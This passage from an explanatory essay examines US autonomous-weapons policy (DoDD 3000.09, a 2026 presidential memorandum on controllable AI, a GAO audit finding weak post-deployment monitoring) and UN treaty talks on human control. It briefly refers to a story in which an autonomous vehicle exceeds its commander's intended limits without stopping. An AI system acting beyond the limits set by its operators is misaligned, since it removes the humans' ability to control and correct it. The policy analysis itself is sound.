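The main US rule uses the word "judgment" instead of "control". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department first issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023.

The choice of words matters because a commander can exercise judgment over the use of force without keeping control of it. For example, a commander may consider the valley, the drones and the likely harm, then send the drones out of radio range. In a 2018 paper the US government explained that human judgment means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control of it. In the same paper it called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right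 level of judgment may differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon.

Critics see that flexibility as a gap in the rule. The Arms Control Association complained that the 2023 revision still didn't clarify what the appropriate levels are. The directive sets out when a system needs an extra review. It doesn't ban any type of weapon, although Lawfare points out that people inside and outside the Pentagon often think it does.

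The directive sorts weapons into semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous, which correspond roughly to a human in, on and out of the loop. The drones in the valley start as operator-supervised weapons but effectively become fully autonomous when their link is jammed.

Three senior officials must approve a weapon that needs the extra review before developers can formally start work on it, and three must approve it again before forces can use it. Some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against missiles are exempt. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for an urgent military need. The Department of Defense also requires developers to show that the weapon performs well in realistic conditions, and requires its users to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

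For the unforeseen case, one provision of the directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator before it continues. The ambulance in the story did neither. It wouldn't have broken the rule, since the directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, but an armed drone that crossed the river in the same way would have.

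The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons. An AI system that ranks a thousand targets for human approval therefore seems to fall outside it, even if the humans approve nearly everything. A drone that picks a few targets in an empty valley, however, needs senior review. The Pentagon has other guidance for AI that gives advice, but its best-known safeguard on human judgment focuses on AI that carries out attacks.

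### A rule under revision

President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to rewrite the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) allowed 90 days, which ended on 3 September. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also gave early September as the deadline. No new version appears to have become public by late November, so the 2023 text is still the latest available.

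The memorandum gives some idea of the direction. It requires AI in national security to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. In one respect this is stricter than the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", because a commander who can't communicate with the drones can't correct them. The requirement also covers software that only gives advice. But the ability to monitor a system is useful only if someone uses it, and the memorandum doesn't require that person to understand the system well enough to notice a mistake.

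An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, gives some reason for doubt. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the office's survey of ten officials, each from a different AI project. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, though monitoring is half of what the White House means by control. Four said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The Pentagon office that helps to teach those principles had filled only three of its ten approved posts by February. Ten officials can't represent more than 300 projects, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage.

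Military doctrine is moving towards less human involvement in each decision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes revised targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April but did not publish. The principles contrast today's systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". They also state that the speed of war and enemies' progress may require completely autonomous systems. On the old automation scale, this is a move from management by consent to management by exception or beyond.

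The same doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tools they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be true of current practice, since the chapter is about the future. But a commander who remains responsible for the timing of attacks that a machine starts will need some way to influence that timing. The doctrine also calls for ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

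Companies can also set limits on how their AI is used, but the US government objects when they do. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. Under the June memorandum, agencies must make sure that no company can switch off or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. The government has a real interest in preventing this, because a commander whose software stops working in battle also loses control. But as a result, the limits depend almost entirely on the government's own rules.

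### Different words for the same standard?

Other governments and organisations use different phrases. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares several, and Hepworth and colleagues report the one a United Nations expert group had adopted by 2025.

| Who | Standard |
|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| United Kingdom | "Appropriate human oversight"; also "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" |
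| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility |
| 42 states in a joint statement, September 2025 | "Meaningful human control" |
| UN expert group | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |

The expert group's phrase combines the American term "judgment" with the campaigners' term "control", and adds an adjective that lets each country decide what the context requires. This makes agreement easier, but it postpones the argument about whether a commander must still be able to stop a weapon after launch. There is also no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the American definitions need updating.

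### The talks in Geneva

Governments negotiate about these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted a text with elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. All its members agreed to the text, but they left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. This was real progress after more than ten years of discussion. To build on it quickly, Human Rights Watch (2026), together with Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, asked the convention's November review conference for one year of negotiations on a new protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

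The conference ran from 16 November until early on 21 November and gave the expert group two more years. According to the Turkish news outlet Anews, the group will keep developing the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and will recommend its legal form in 2028. A binding protocol is possible but not guaranteed. Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how well countries apply the existing convention.

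The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Russia has argued for years that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The United States has preferred non-binding measures, such as the political declaration on military AI that it launched in 2023. Their argument has some force, since the law already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. But those duties fall on people, and the law doesn't specify how much a commander has to know about a machine that chooses targets, or how long it may act alone.

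The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) saw the outcome as a missed opportunity. According to Anews, the ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict all others. Since 2021 it has proposed limits on the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene in time.

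**A treaty has many supporters.** In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations, and Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries speaking for a treaty at the conference. The coalition wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the new mandate a significant achievement because the path to a treaty "is still open".

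Under the Red Cross proposal, the drones that hunt launchers for two hours in the empty valley could probably be legal, as long as they behaved predictably and the commander could intervene. Drones that hunted enemy soldiers in the same valley would be illegal, however well they worked. Under the American directive, either use could go ahead if senior officials decided that it left commanders an appropriate level of judgment.

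Treaty supporters could take the matter to the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations without consensus. Countries did something similar with landmines, leaving the convention's process and agreeing on a ban in 1997. The United States and Russia never joined it. An autonomous weapons treaty made this way could define human control much more clearly than a consensus text, but it might not bind the armed forces most likely to use the weapons.
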